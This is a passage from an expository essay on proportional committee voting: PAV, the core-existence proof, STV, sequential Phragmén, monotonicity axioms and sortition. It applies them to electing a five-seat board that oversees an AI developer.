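A committee can be in the core and still be unfair in some respects, as a case from the same paper shows. Three voters fill six seats. The first two both approve the same two candidates, and each also approves one that nobody else does. The third approves three other people. The first two voters are two-thirds of the electorate, so one would expect their four candidates to take four of the six seats. Because of a tie, PAV may instead elect only three of the four, along with all three of the third voter's candidates. No group can object, because the first voter already has everyone they approve and would gain nothing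 from joining an objection. Peters, Pierczynski and colleagues point out in *Market-Based Explanations of Collective Decisions* that even the strongest axioms only exclude certain bad committees.

### The proof that the core is never empty

An axiom cannot serve as a requirement if some elections have no committee that meets it. For years nobody knew whether every election has a committee in the core. Peters showed that a core committee exists whenever there are at most eight seats or at most 15 candidates. In December 2025, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues still called the general case a major open problem in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*. By May 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters had proved in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* that a core committee exists whenever voters cast at most seven different ballots.

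In September 2026 the same three researchers published a proof for all elections in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*. In a long interactive session, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the paper's central voting rule and the proof that it works. The researchers had at first hoped only for an approximate result. They pressed the model for better bounds and suggested a stronger property, which they call core+, as a more ambitious target.

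The ABCVotingLean project has verified the existence theorem in Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. This is reassuring if the rule is ever used to elect overseers for OpenAI, because people can trust the theorem without trusting OpenAI's model. The vote-counting software would still need its own checks.

The proof uses imaginary payments, somewhat like those in the Method of Equal Shares. A committee passes if there is some way to arrange payments that meets four conditions:

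1. Every member has a budget of 1 and divides it between the winners they approve and a reserve.
2. No member pays any winner more than they keep in reserve.
3. The supporters of each losing candidate hold less than one quota in reserve between them.
4. No winner receives more than one quota.

The third condition prevents neglect, in which a candidate loses even though their supporters still have a full quota unused. Those supporters have a good case that their candidate should have won. The fourth prevents overcharging, in which a group uses up its claim on winners who should have taken less of it.

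For the committee that PAV elects in the example, it is enough for members to split their budgets evenly between their approved winners and their reserve.

| Members | Payment to each approved winner | Reserve per member | Each winner receives | Reserve behind the losing candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ¼ | ¼ | 12.5 | No a-candidate lost |
| 30 | ½ | ½ | 15 | 15, behind b2 |
| 20 | ½ | ½ | 10 | 10, behind c2 |

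Every total is below 20, so all four conditions hold. If b2 replaced c1, the twenty would have nobody to pay. They would have 20 in unspent money available for c1, and the third condition would fail.

Such payments prove that a committee is in the core. Suppose a group wants to replace the committee with its own set of candidates, T. Let each member of the group pay the old amount to any current winner who is also in T, and an amount equal to their reserve to each newcomer they approve. Every member strictly prefers T, so each approves more newcomers than lost winners. By the second condition, a payment to a newcomer is at least as large as any payment to a lost winner. Each member therefore pays at least their whole budget of 1, so the group's total payment is at least the number of its members.

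Current winners in T receive at most one quota each, and newcomers receive less than one quota each, so the candidates in T receive less than one quota each on average. The group therefore has too few members to claim as many seats as there are candidates in T, and its objection fails.

We must still show that every election has a committee with payments like these. A swap shows why PAV nearly provides one. Adding c1 as a sixth overseer to the committee of a1, a2, a3, b1 and b2 raises the PAV score by 20, which equals the reserve that the twenty hold. Removing b2 to return to five overseers lowers the score by only 15. The swap therefore raises the score by 5, so the original committee cannot have had the highest score.

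The same thing happens in general. Adding a loser raises the score by the total reserve of that candidate's supporters, under even payments. In a committee with one member too many, removing a member lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1) on average, which is 16.7 in the example, so at least one member can be removed with a loss no greater than that. If the loser's supporters hold a full quota, n/k, in reserve, adding the loser and removing that member raises the score. No swap can raise the score of a committee that already has the highest PAV score, so such a committee meets the third condition.

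Even payments can still break the fourth condition. Becker and colleagues give a case with four voters and eight seats, where the quota is half a voter. The first two voters both approve two shared candidates, and each also approves one personal favourite. The other two voters both approve six other people. PAV may elect the six and the two shared candidates. The first two voters are half the electorate, so they could claim four seats. That is enough for the shared candidates and both favourites, and would give each of the two voters three approved winners instead of two. Under even payments, each of them pays ⅓ to each shared winner. Each shared winner then collects ⅔, which is more than the quota, so the two voters are paying too much for the winners they have.

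The new rule, called the harmonic entropy rule, allows uneven payments when the fourth condition requires them. For each committee, it selects the payments that spread members' budgets most evenly while meeting the first, second and fourth conditions. The committee with the most even spread wins. The rule does not explicitly require the third condition, but the proof shows that the winning committee meets it.

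The difficult part was finding the right measure of evenness. Becker and colleagues define it through the Robin Hood operation, which funds a new payment by cutting a member's largest shares down to a common level. If a budget is split into ½, ⅓ and ⅙, the operation cuts the two larger shares to 5/18 each, leaves the ⅙ unchanged, and creates a new share of 5/18. Repeating it eventually makes all the shares equal.

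An even split into d shares has the value 1 + ½ + … + 1/(d − 1), the same as under PAV. The value of an uneven split is found by applying the operation until the shares are equal, taking the value of that even split, and subtracting, for each step, the largest share before that step. The split into ½, ⅓ and ⅙ has a value of about 1.30, compared with 1.5 for three equal shares. By design, each new share raises the value by exactly the largest existing share. The second condition makes this amount the member's reserve, so the PAV swap works again.

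The rest of the proof is the same as before. Suppose a loser's supporters hold at least a quota in reserve. Adding that candidate, and using the Robin Hood operation to make room for the new payments, raises the total value by at least a quota. If the newcomer would collect more than a quota, a blend of the old and new payments brings the amount down to the limit. To determine whom to remove, members spend their reserves on approved winners who have not reached the limit. Total spending cannot exceed n, so at least one of the k + 1 winners receives at most n/(k + 1). Removing that person, and letting their supporters keep the money as their new reserve, lowers the value by at most n/(k + 1), which is less than the addition gained. A committee with the highest value cannot be improved in this way, so it meets all four conditions and is in the core.

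The argument also yields a practical method, because it applies to any committee that no single swap improves by much, not only to the best one. A computer can start with any committee and keep making swaps that raise the value by more than a small fixed amount. The value has an upper limit, so the search must stop, and the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the election's size. Starting from a1, a2, a3, b1 and b2, replacing b2 with c1 raises the value from 136.7 to 141.7, and no further swap helps. Finding the committee with the highest value in a large election is as hard as computing PAV.

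The new rule changes little for a five-seat board, because PAV already reaches the core at that size. In the example, the two rules pick the same committee. The payments may be more useful than the rule. A committee has payments that meet the four conditions exactly when it satisfies core+, which also lets members put a fraction of their vote into a rival coalition. Core+ implies EJR+, so it rules out the committee that left out d. Under that committee, each of d's fifty supporters approves only one winner and must keep at least ½ in reserve, so the reserves behind d total at least 25, above the limit of 20. After a vote, organisers could publish the payments next to the anonymous ballots, and anyone could confirm by addition that the committee meets the conditions.

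### Ranked ballots and the single transferable vote

Ranked ballots don't clearly show which candidates a member finds acceptable, so the axioms for them use the top of each ranking instead. The philosopher Michael Dummett proposed the standard one, proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC), in 1984. A group is a solid coalition for a set of candidates if every member ranks those candidates, in any order, above all others. As Brill and Peters state the axiom, a solid coalition of at least ℓq members must get at least ℓ of its candidates elected, or all of them if there are fewer than ℓ. If each camp in the example ranks its own candidates first, PSC requires two a-candidates, one b-candidate and one c-candidate, as lower quota does.

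The single transferable vote (STV) meets this axiom. Each ballot first counts for its top candidate. A candidate who reaches the quota wins a seat, and their votes beyond the quota pass to the next choices on those ballots. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and their ballots move on to the next choice. This continues until all the seats are full.

STV elections generally use a smaller quota than voters divided by seats. The Droop quota is the smallest whole number of votes that at most k candidates can reach, which is 17 for 100 ballots and five seats. If every camp ranks its own candidates in numerical order, a1 starts with 50 votes, wins, and passes 33 to a2, who also wins and passes 16 to a3. With 30 votes, b1 wins and passes 13 to b2, and c1 wins with 20 and passes 3 to c2. Four seats are now full and nobody else has 17 votes, so the lowest candidate,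 c2, drops out. If all twenty members of that camp rank b2 next, b2 and a3 tie at 16 votes each. If even one of them prefers a3 or ranks nobody else, a3 wins.

STV satisfies PSC because a solid coalition's votes stay with its candidates as long as any of them is still in the count, and each winner uses up only one quota of those votes. Suppose a coalition with three quotas has elected one candidate and has only two left in the count. It still has at least two quotas of votes for those two, so at least one of them has a full quota and is elected rather than eliminated.

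The choice of quota also affects majorities. If 51 of the 100 members form one camp, they make up 2.55 Hare quotas, so the axioms guarantee them only two of the five seats. With the Droop quota, they are guaranteed three. A majority of the assembly could then always get a majority of the board, which many people would expect from an election. Becker and colleagues prove that core committees also exist for the Droop quota, and a computer can find them in polynomial time.

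PSC has a weakness similar to EJR's. If fourteen of the thirty who favour b1 and b2 put a1 first, only sixteen still rank the two b-candidates above everyone else, and PSC guarantees them no seats under either quota. STV would still elect b1 in this case, but only by luck, because a1 would have far more votes than needed and some would transfer back to the b-candidates. Brill and Peters propose a more robust axiom, rank-PJR+, which STV sometimes violates. A less familiar method, the expanding approvals rule, always satisfies it. Approval ballots with PAV are probably the simpler choice for a new institution, unless its members strongly want to distinguish their favourites from their compromises.

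### Should the board be proportional at all?

Requiring proportionality can lower the total number of approvals the winners receive. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Justified Representation*, found that in the worst case even JR divides this total by about half the square root of the number of seats, or by about five for a body of 100 seats. The losses in their simulated elections were far smaller. Requiring JR never reduces the largest possible number of voters who approve at least one winner. In the example, replacing the five most-approved candidates with the PAV committee lowers total approvals from 210 to 200 and raises the number of members with an approved overseer from 80 to 100.

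A more troubling objection is that a proportional rule will seat people who are hostile to oversight. Suppose the twenty, instead of wanting to stop risky training runs, think the board should not exist, and c1 and c2 have promised to vote against every inspection and every delay. The ballots would be the same, so each axiom would still guarantee this camp its seat. Someone who thinks the board exists to prevent disasters could reasonably ask why a fifth of it should go to people who want it to fail.

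How much power one hostile overseer out of five has depends on the board's voting rules and on who holds the other seats. The standard reply, that a seat is not a veto, holds when the other four can outvote that overseer. But if blocking a release takes a unanimous vote, one hostile overseer can stop the board from blocking any release. Majority voting can also make that overseer decisive. On a board with two a-overseers, two b-overseers and one c-overseer, any two camps can form a majority, so the twenty have as much voting power as the fifty. The twenty have no voting power on the PAV committee, because its three a-overseers are a majority by themselves.

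A hostile overseer can also do harm without winning a board vote, by telling the developer what the board suspects and what it plans to inspect next. Proportional rules make it easier for such a person to get a seat, so the board would need enforceable confidentiality rules and a way to remove members who break them.

Electing the most-approved candidates is worse, though, when the hostile camp is large. If 51 of the assembly's 100 members opposed oversight and approved the same five candidates, that rule would give them all five seats, a weakness that Aziz and colleagues point out. Under a proportional rule, the other 49 would be guaranteed two seats if they agreed on their candidates, enough to ask questions and publish a dissent. Nobody designing the institution knows which camp will be larger in ten years, and a developer with money to spend on persuasion has good reason to try to influence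 that.

Removing hostile candidates from the list beforehand raises the same problem as a test of competence, since a developer might call anyone who wants to halt a training run hostile. It seems better to settle whether oversight should exist, and what overseers must do, before electing anyone. A legislature or an assembly can decide both questions by majority. An overseer who then refused to do the job could be removed for that refusal rather than for an unpopular opinion.

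Designers can also raise the threshold for a seat by shrinking the board. On a board of three, a group needs a third of the assembly's 100 members to claim a seat, so neither a hostile nor a cautious camp of twenty would be guaranteed one. A more selective approach is to keep five proportional seats and let any single overseer demand documents, but require a majority to block a release. The power to demand documents is of almost no use to a hostile overseer, since the developer already has them, but a worried minority with one seat could use it to get information the majority had preferred not to ask for.

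## Theorems on monotonicity and its conflict with proportionality

The proportionality axioms compare one set of winners with one set of ballots, but a board of overseers has to last for years. A legislature may add a seat, or an overseer may resign. Members of the assembly also need to know that approving a candidate will not hurt that candidate. The monotonicity axioms address some of these concerns. Committee monotonicity protects winners when the same ballots are used to fill more seats, and support monotonicity protects winners who gain an approval or a higher place on a ranked ballot.

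Violations of monotonicity could do harm on this kind of board. If adding a seat and recounting the ballots would unseat an overseer whom a developer dislikes, the developer could remove that overseer by campaigning for a larger board, which would look public-spirited. If extra approvals can make a candidate lose a seat, careful assembly members will start leaving people they trust off their ballots.

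### A winner who loses when the board grows

Suppose the 100 members vote on three candidates, a, b and c. Thirty approve a and c, thirty approve b and c, twenty approve only a, and twenty approve only b. With one seat to fill, PAV elects c, who has 60 approvals against 50 each for a and b. With two seats, it elects a and b.

| Board of two | PAV score | Members with no approved overseer |
|---|---|---|
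| a and b | 100 | 0 |
| a and c | 95 | 20 |
| b and c | 95 | 20 |

So c wins a seat when the board has one member but loses it when the board has two. *Monotonicity axioms in approval-based multi-winner voting rules* (Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus, 2019) uses the same pattern of ballots as a counterexample against two other rules, and credits Thiele with proving in 1895 that PAV violates committee monotonicity.

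The harmonic entropy rule, which always elects a committee in the core, makes the same switch. Becker and colleagues prove that a committee's value under this rule never exceeds its PAV score, and that the two are equal whenever even payments give no winner more than a quota. With one seat, the quota is 100 and the sixty supporters of c pay ½ each, or 30 in total, so c has a value of 60. Neither a nor b can have more than 50. With two seats, the quota is 50 and a and b receive 25 each, so together they have a value of 100. The other two boards can have at most 95. The rule therefore violates committee monotonicity, which Becker and colleagues do not discuss.

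The two rules cause this switch. The core does not require it, because the board of a and c is also in the core. With two seats, a group needs 50 members to claim one seat and all 100 to claim both. Only the twenty who approve b alone would gain from a claim for b, which is fewer than the 50 needed. The thirty who approve a and c already have everyone they want, so no proposal for both seats could make all 100 better off. A rule could therefore elect c to a board of one, a and c to a board of two, and all three candidates to a board of three, and always stay in the core.

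The switch is less clearly a mistake. The board of a and b gives every member exactly one approved overseer, whereas keeping c gives thirty members two and leaves twenty with none. In *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) recall an old example in which voters lie along a line from left to right. The natural single winner is in the middle, but the natural pair is a moderate from each side. The researchers accept that committee monotonicity makes some committees less representative, but argue that many applications need it because the number of winners may change.

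If the law fixes the number of overseers before the vote, nobody sees the violation. But if the board grows mid-term, applying PAV again would dismiss a sitting overseer who had done nothing wrong and whom 60 of the 100 members had approved.

### Rules that never unseat anyone

A rule satisfies committee monotonicity if it fills the seats one at a time and ignores the total number. Keeping the result proportional is difficult. For example, sequential PAV gives each seat to the candidate who would add the most to the PAV score of the winners so far, but it can violate even JR.

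A rule that the Swedish mathematician Phragmén devised in the 1890s does better. It works as if every member earned one coin a minute and a seat cost 60 coins. As soon as a candidate's supporters hold 60 coins between them, they spend them all to elect that candidate. In the example, the supporters of c can pay after one minute. The supporters of a then have 20 coins left, all from the members who approve only a. They earn 50 coins a minute, so they reach 60 after another 48 seconds. The supporters of b reach 60 at the same moment, so a tie-break decides which of the two is elected next. Enlarging the board only continues the process, so c keeps the seat.

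This rule, sequential Phragmén, also satisfies PJR+. Becker and colleagues note that its payments meet three of their four conditions, all except the requirement that members keep a reserve as large as their biggest payment. Those three are enough for PJR+. If a group of members as large as ℓ quotas all approve the same losing candidate, they have less than one quota unspent, so they have spent more than ℓ − 1 quotas. No winner received more than one quota, so the group's money went to at least ℓ winners, each approved by someone in the group.

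According to Becker and colleagues, Jianan Lin and Chenhao Wang proved in 2026 that sequential Phragmén comes within a factor of two of the core. No group can object to the result if groups must have twice as many members per seat as the core requires. With 100 members and five seats, a group would need 40 members for each seat it claims instead of 20.

Sequential Phragmén does not satisfy EJR, and it is not clear whether any committee-monotone rule can. *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat, June 2025) called this a major open problem. The 2026 proof that the core is never empty does not solve it, because the rule used in the proof drops c in the example above. Another rule that always selects core committees might still be committee monotone.

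Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus did prove one conflict, with an axiom called perfect representation. The axiom applies when the voters can split into equal groups, one per seat, so that each group has a different winner whom all its members approve. The rule must then elect a committee that allows such a split. Suppose six voters choose among three engineers and two lawyers, and each voter approves a different pair of one engineer and one lawyer. With two seats, perfect representation requires the two lawyers, each representing three voters. With three seats, it requires the three engineers, each representing two voters, so adding a seat replaces both original members.

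This clash is less worrying than it looks. In this example, PAV keeps both lawyers and adds an engineer, and this board is in the core. Every voter has an approved winner, and no two voters share the same pair of favourites, so no group is large enough to claim seats that would make all its members better off. Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus consider the result mostly of theoretical interest because rules that satisfy perfect representation are hard to compute.

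PAV seems the better choice for a board fixed at five seats, since it guarantees the core exactly. Sequential Phragmén is preferable if the board is likely to grow. Its guarantee is weaker, but adding seats doesn't change the order in which earlier members were elected.

### Filling a vacancy

When an overseer resigns, promoting the next candidate in the order of election can break proportionality. In the earlier election with seven candidates and camps of fifty, thirty and twenty, sequential Phragmén elects a1, b1, a2, c1 and a3, in that order, with b2 and c2 next. If c1 resigns and b2 moves up, the camp of twenty has no overseer it approves of, even though it still makes up a full quota and c2 is available.

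Committee monotonicity does not prevent this, because it applies only when seats are added. One solution is to delete c1 from the ballots and count again. In this example, the recount gives the empty seat to c2 and leaves everyone else in place, but with other ballots it might unseat someone. A safer rule keeps the remaining overseers in their seats and gives the vacancy to the candidate who adds most to the PAV score. Here c2 would add 20 and b2 only 15. Since this is a step of sequential PAV, it does not guarantee JR, and a fresh election would be wise after two or three such replacements.

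### Gaining approvals and losing the seat

Under PAV, a winner who gains one more approval stays on the committee, provided that the rule breaks ties in a fixed order. The extra approval cannot lower the score of any committee that includes the winner, and it leaves the scores of all other committees unchanged, so a committee that includes the winner still comes first.

The same argument works for the harmonic entropy rule. A member who newly approves a winner can pay that winner nothing, so every earlier payment plan remains possible. Committees without the winner keep their old value. One rule can therefore guarantee both the core and this form of support monotonicity for a board of any size. This follows from the definitions of Becker and colleagues, although they do not draw the conclusion themselves.

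The protection is weaker when a member adds several winners at once. Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus distinguish a strong version of the axiom, in which all of them must keep their seats, from a weak version, in which at least one must. PAV satisfies only the weak version. A smaller variant of their example shows why, with 51 voters and four seats:

- Twenty voters approve only z.
- Twenty-seven approve one of x1, x2 and x3 and one of y1, y2 and y3, with three voters for each of the nine pairs.
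- One approves x1 and x2, and another approves all three x-candidates.
- Two approve y1 and y2.

The twenty guarantee z a seat. The other three seats go to the x-candidates, because the x-board scores 50.33 and the y-board 50. Now suppose the voter who approves only x1 and x2 starts to approve x3 and z as well, both of whom are winning. This voter would then have four approved winners instead of two on the x-board, which adds 0.58 to its score, and one instead of none on the y-board, which adds 1. The y-board then wins by 51 to 50.92.

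x3 lost its seat after gaining an approval, and x1 and x2 lost theirs too. The voter previously had two approved overseers on the board and now has only z. The weak version of the axiom is satisfied only because z, whose seat was never at risk, stays on the board. The harmonic entropy rule gives the same two results, since no winner on either board receives more than the quota of 12.75 under even payments.

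A member who understood this would leave z off the ballot. Proportional rules give less weight to members who already support a winner, so a member can gain by hiding support for a candidate who will win anyway. Doing this safely requires good information about other people's votes, and if too many of z's supporters tried it, z would lose.

Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus think the weak version is enough when each voter needs just one representative, but are less sure when the number of representatives matters. The number does matter on a board that decides by majority vote, so the strong version would be worth having there. Of the nine rules they examined, only two satisfied the strong version for changes to existing ballots. One elects the most-approved candidates, the other is a closely related rule, and neither satisfies even JR.

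They left open whether any rule can combine the strong version with JR, PJR or EJR, and Kehne and colleagues still listed the question for EJR as open in 2025. Peters gave some reason for pessimism in 2018 by proving that a similar condition conflicts with an axiom even weaker than JR. Under that condition, voters never lose winners they like by approving more of the candidates they like. But neither condition implies the other, so the proof does not apply to the strong version.

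Perfect representation can also conflict with monotonicity when new voters join. In another proof by Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus, twelve voters fill three seats, and then three new voters approve the same two winners. Perfect representation now requires one of those two winners to lose. PAV avoids this because it satisfies the strong version of monotonicity when the extra support comes from new voters.

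### Adding a lottery

Kehne and colleagues look at these problems from the candidates' side. They want candidates with similar supporters to be treated similarly, which no rule can guarantee without randomness. In the three-candidate example, a and b have mirror-image support, but only one of them can join c on a board of two. A lottery can at least give a and b the same chance of being chosen.

The main rule, Softmax-GJCR, adds randomness to an existing method that satisfies EJR+, and every board it can produce still satisfies EJR+. An extra approval never lowers a candidate's chance of a seat. The rule therefore combines proportionality with support monotonicity, but the monotonicity applies only to the chance of a seat, so a candidate who gains an approval can still fail to get one in the draw.

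The rule also limits how much one voter can change any candidate's chance of winning. PAV, by contrast, can be very sensitive. Kehne and colleagues cite a proof that one additional approval can replace its entire committee. The approval must go to a losing candidate, because a winner who gains one keeps their seat. For k seats and n voters, the rule's limit grows with k³/n, multiplied by logarithmic factors. With five seats and 100 members, k³/n is already 1.25, and a probability can never change by more than 1 anyway. The guarantee would therefore give an assembly of this size little or no protection, though it would be strong in a vote among a million people.

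Kehne and colleagues also prove that under any lottery that always satisfies JR, one voter can sometimes change a candidate's chance of selection by an amount on the order of k/n, which is 5 percentage points here.

People who accept an assembly drawn by lot may also accept a lottery to decide a close final seat. But they would need to trust the draw, and a developer unhappy with the result could easily attack it. A fixed rule with published ballots is easier to defend because anyone can repeat the count.

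### Tests that a board should not fail by becoming more popular

Monotonicity can also be a condition on the proportionality tests. A board that passes should still pass if some members then approve more of its overseers. PJR and EJR violate this condition, as Dong and Peters show with a small example that is easy to adapt to five seats and 100 members.

Thirty members approve p1, p2 and p3, another thirty approve only p1 and p2, and the remaining forty approve r1, r2 and r3. The board consists of p1, p3, r1, r2 and r3. The sixty who approve p1 and p2 make up three quotas but agree on only two candidates, so EJR requires that at least one of them approve two overseers on the board. The thirty who approve p1, p2 and p3 each approve two, and the board satisfies both PJR and EJR.

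Now the other thirty approve p3 too, so each of them has two approved overseers on the board instead of one. But the sixty now agree on three candidates, which entitles them to three seats, and they have two. The added approvals for p3, who is already on the board, therefore make the same board fail both tests. The board failed PJR+ and EJR+ even before this change, because all sixty approve p2, who was not elected.

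Dong and Peters prove that this is the essential difference between the old tests and the new ones. Besides monotonicity and lower quota, they use two conditions that nearly all proportionality tests meet:

- Independence of losers: a committee that passes still passes if losing candidates leave the list.
- Robustness to fully satisfied voters: a committee that passes still passes if some voters cut their ballots down to winners they had already approved.

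Any test that meets all four conditions must reject every committee that PJR+ rejects. The example above contains most of the proof. If a test accepted the board under the original ballots, monotonicity would require it to still accept the board after the thirty add p3. The assembly then splits into two separate camps of 60 and 40, and lower quota entitles the larger camp to at least three seats. The board gives it only two, so the test cannot have accepted the board under the original ballots. For more complicated ballots, the proof uses independence of losers to remove irrelevant candidates and robustness to fully satisfied voters to simplify the ballots outside the group.

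If the test also depends only on how many winners each voter approves, it must reject everything that EJR+ rejects. Dong and Peters also consider tests in which every complaint comes from a group that agrees on some losing candidate, and would still hold if all the group's members copied the ballot of any one of them. They prove that EJR+ is the strictest of these tests that require exactly lower quota for separate camps. This result doesn't cover the core, because a group objecting under the core need not agree on any candidate.

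The core is also monotone. When a member approves another winner, their total for the current board rises by one and their total for any rival proposal rises by at most one, so no new objection can arise.

Independence of losers guarantees that a committee that passes will still pass if losing candidates withdraw. However, withdrawals may also let a failing committee pass, as happened when c1 and c2 disappeared from the list before the vote. An auditor should therefore test the board against the longest available list of candidates, including anyone who withdrew.

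A rule can fail monotonicity even if it always chooses boards that pass a monotone test. In the example with 51 voters, the x-board satisfied EJR+ before the voter approved x3 and z, so it still satisfied it afterwards, but PAV switched to a board with a slightly higher score. A rule cannot simply keep the previous winners, because its outcome depends only on the final ballots, and the same final ballots could have come from two earlier elections with different winners. This helps to explain why the question of strong support monotonicity has been so hard to settle.

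### Ranked ballots

STV violates both monotonicity axioms, as one set of ballots shows. Suppose 42 members rank a first, then b, then c; 28 rank b, then c, then a; and 30 rank c, then b, then a.

With one seat, a candidate needs 51 votes. Nobody has that many, so b is eliminated with 28, and those ballots move to c, who wins with 58. With two seats, the quota falls to 34. Candidate a meets it immediately, and the 8 surplus votes pass to b, who takes the second seat with 36. Candidate c, who won when there was only one seat, is not elected.

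For support monotonicity, suppose that in the one-seat example 15 of the members who ranked c last move c to first and leave the rest of their ranking unchanged. Now c has 45 votes, b has 28 and a has 27, so a drops out instead of b. a's remaining supporters all prefer b to c, so b wins with 55 votes. c loses because it gained 15 supporters.

The same thing can happen with the last seat on a board of five. If four camps of 51 members join the assembly, each with its own favourite, the assembly has 304 members and the quota is 51. The four favourites then win with no surplus votes, and the other three candidates compete for the fifth seat exactly as above.

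Until recently, no known rule for ranked ballots combined committee monotonicity with proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC), the axiom that STV satisfies. The older rules depend on a quota that changes with the number of seats. Aziz and colleagues found two ways to satisfy both axioms. The simpler one starts with all the candidates, uses STV to fill one seat fewer than there are candidates, and removes the loser. It repeats this with the remaining candidates until the board is the right size.

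The method still satisfies PSC because a coalition can lose candidates without violating it while more remain than the coalition is entitled to elect. Once exactly that number remain, STV's guarantee protects them all from removal. On the ballots above, this method removes c first and then a, so it elects b to a board of one and a and b to a board of two.

Their other solution, the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, fills the board one seat at a time. It treats every set of candidates like a party whose voters are the members who rank exactly those candidates above all others. For each seat, it divides each set's number of voters by one more than the number of seats the set already has. The set with the highest result gets the seat, unless all its candidates have already won. The rule then repeats the comparison among smaller sets inside that one until a single new candidate remains.

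On the same ballots, 58 voters support the set of b and c, more than support any other set of one or two candidates. Within that set, c has 30 first choices and b has 28, so c wins the first seat. The set's support is then divided by two, giving 29, while a has 42 and wins the next seat. The rule therefore elects c to a board of one, and c and a to a board of two.

The proof that this rule satisfies PSC uses imaginary money again. Every member has one unit, and each of the k seats costs n/(k + 1), so exactly the price of one seat remains at the end. Because the rule always serves the most underrepresented set first, members of a coalition that is still short of seats have paid only for the coalition's own candidates. Suppose a coalition deserves ℓ seats but ends with at most ℓ − 1. Its members began with more than the price of ℓ seats, so they have more than the price of one seat left. This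 is impossible, because the whole assembly has only the price of one seat left.

When members rank only some of the candidates, the Solid Coalition Refinement rule also keeps the same winners if the organisers discard ballots that rank only losers. Other researchers had conjectured that no rule satisfying PSC could have this property. STV lacks it because discarding those ballots lowers the quota, which can change the winners. The property would be useful after a dispute over invalid ballots, since the organisers could ignore any that ranked no winner.

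Support monotonicity is harder to establish. In the example, the new rule still elects c after the 15 members move c to the top, but this one case doesn't prove that the rule always satisfies support monotonicity. Aziz and colleagues describe the compatibility of PSC with support monotonicity as an open question.

They also prove that committee monotonicity rules out much more than PSC. They use Rank-JR, the weakest of the rank-based axioms that Brill and Peters proposed. It treats each member's top r choices as approvals and requires JR for every value of r. Suppose four groups of 25 members rank e, f, g and h first, respectively, and all rank m second.

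With two seats, the quota is 50. If m lost, at least two groups would not have their favourite on the board. Two such groups make up a full quota, and all their voters rank m in their top two, but none would have either of their top two choices on the board. Rank-JR therefore requires m to win. With four seats, the quota is 25, so each group can claim its own favourite, and these four candidates fill the board. Any rule that satisfies Rank-JR must therefore elect m to a board of two and leave m off a board of four.

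PSC avoids the conflict only because it ignores shared second choices. None of the four groups is big enough to claim one of two seats, so PSC places no requirement on who is elected. The Solid Coalition Refinement rule then elects two of the four favourites, and half the assembly gets neither its first nor its second choice. The expanding approvals rule satisfies Rank-JR, so it would elect m, the shared second choice, and everyone would get their first or second choice. But m would have to leave if the board later grew to four.

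## Theorems on drawing the assembly by lot

The proportionality axioms guarantee seats to groups of assembly members, so they protect a group of citizens only if the draw puts enough of that group in the assembly. Suppose 20% of the public would side with the camp that favours c1 and c2. If organisers draw 100 people at random and everyone accepts, this camp will have 20 members on average, exactly one quota. But there is a 46% chance that it will have 19 or fewer and lose its guarantee of a seat.

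A larger assembly does not help a camp that is exactly at the threshold. With 1,000 members, the quota is 200 and the camp has a 49% chance of falling short. The larger size does help camps a little above the threshold, because it reduces the typical error in a camp's share from 4 percentage points to 1.3. In an assembly of 100, a camp with 25% of the public still has a 10% chance of getting fewer than 20 members, while a camp with 15% has an 11% chance of getting 20 or more.

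A camp that loses the guarantee may still win a seat. When the camps are separate, PAV gives a seat to any camp with at least 17 of the 100 members and a candidate of its own. To win all five seats, the other camps would need at least 17 members for each seat, or 85 in total, but only 83 members are left. The camp has a 19% chance of getting fewer than 17 members.

A random draw aligns a small jury with the public only on average over many draws, although advocates of election by jury say the alignment is perfect. If 55% of the public prefer a cautious official, a jury of 24 will have a majority for the other side in 24% of draws and will split evenly in another 14%. Even with 100 members, the other side will have a majority in 13% of draws.

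### Volunteers and trait quotas

These figures assume that everyone accepts the invitation. In practice, *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) explains, organisers invite thousands of people at random and then choose the assembly from those who volunteer. Different groups volunteer at different rates, and a simple lottery within the pool of volunteers reproduces the imbalance. If the camp of 20% volunteers at half the rate of everyone else, it makes up only 11% of the pool. Its chance of getting 20 places out of 100 is then below 1%, so a moderate difference in willingness to volunteer distorts the assembly far more than bad luck in the draw.

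The usual remedy is to set a lower and an upper limit on the number of places for people with a given trait. Organisers call these limits quotas, but "trait quotas" avoids confusion with the quota of voters that earns a seat. In an example from Flanigan and colleagues, 18% of the public are "not very concerned" about climate change, so the organisers of a climate assembly might reserve between 16 and 20 of its 100 places for such people, even if they make up only 5% of the pool.

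A group can still lose its seat on a board under a range like this. Suppose people who distrust AI companies are 20% of the public, and organisers reserve between 18 and 22 places for them. The selection method might pick 18 every time. Even if organisers require an average of 20, the group would still fall below 20 in some draws. Only a lower limit of 20 guarantees the group a full quota of voters.

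Trait quotas also protect only the groups that organisers think of in advance. A simple lottery of the whole population represents every group correctly on average, including groups that nobody asks about, such as Flanigan and colleagues' example of people whose politics Bruce Springsteen's lyrics have shaped. Organisers cannot set a quota for every trait, because each quota reduces the number of possible assemblies, and too many can leave none. They would also have to guess which disagreements will matter when members vote on overseers, and members may change their minds during deliberation.

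### Equalising each volunteer's chance

Many lotteries can satisfy the same trait quotas. Some give a few volunteers near-certain places and leave other volunteers almost no chance. Equal odds for everyone are usually impossible, because members of a scarce group need better odds than the rest.

Leximin, an algorithm that organisers now use widely, raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the trait quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose an alternative called Goldilocks, which tries to avoid both very low and very high chances. It minimises

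max/avg + γ × avg/min,

where the three quantities are the highest, average and lowest chance of selection, and γ sets how much the low chances matter. Take a pool of 1,000 volunteers for 100 places, so that the average is 10%, and let γ be 1. A lottery with chances from 5% to 100% scores 10 + 2 = 12. One with chances from 4% to 40% scores 4 + 2.5 = 6.5, so Goldilocks prefers it, although its lowest chance is slightly worse.

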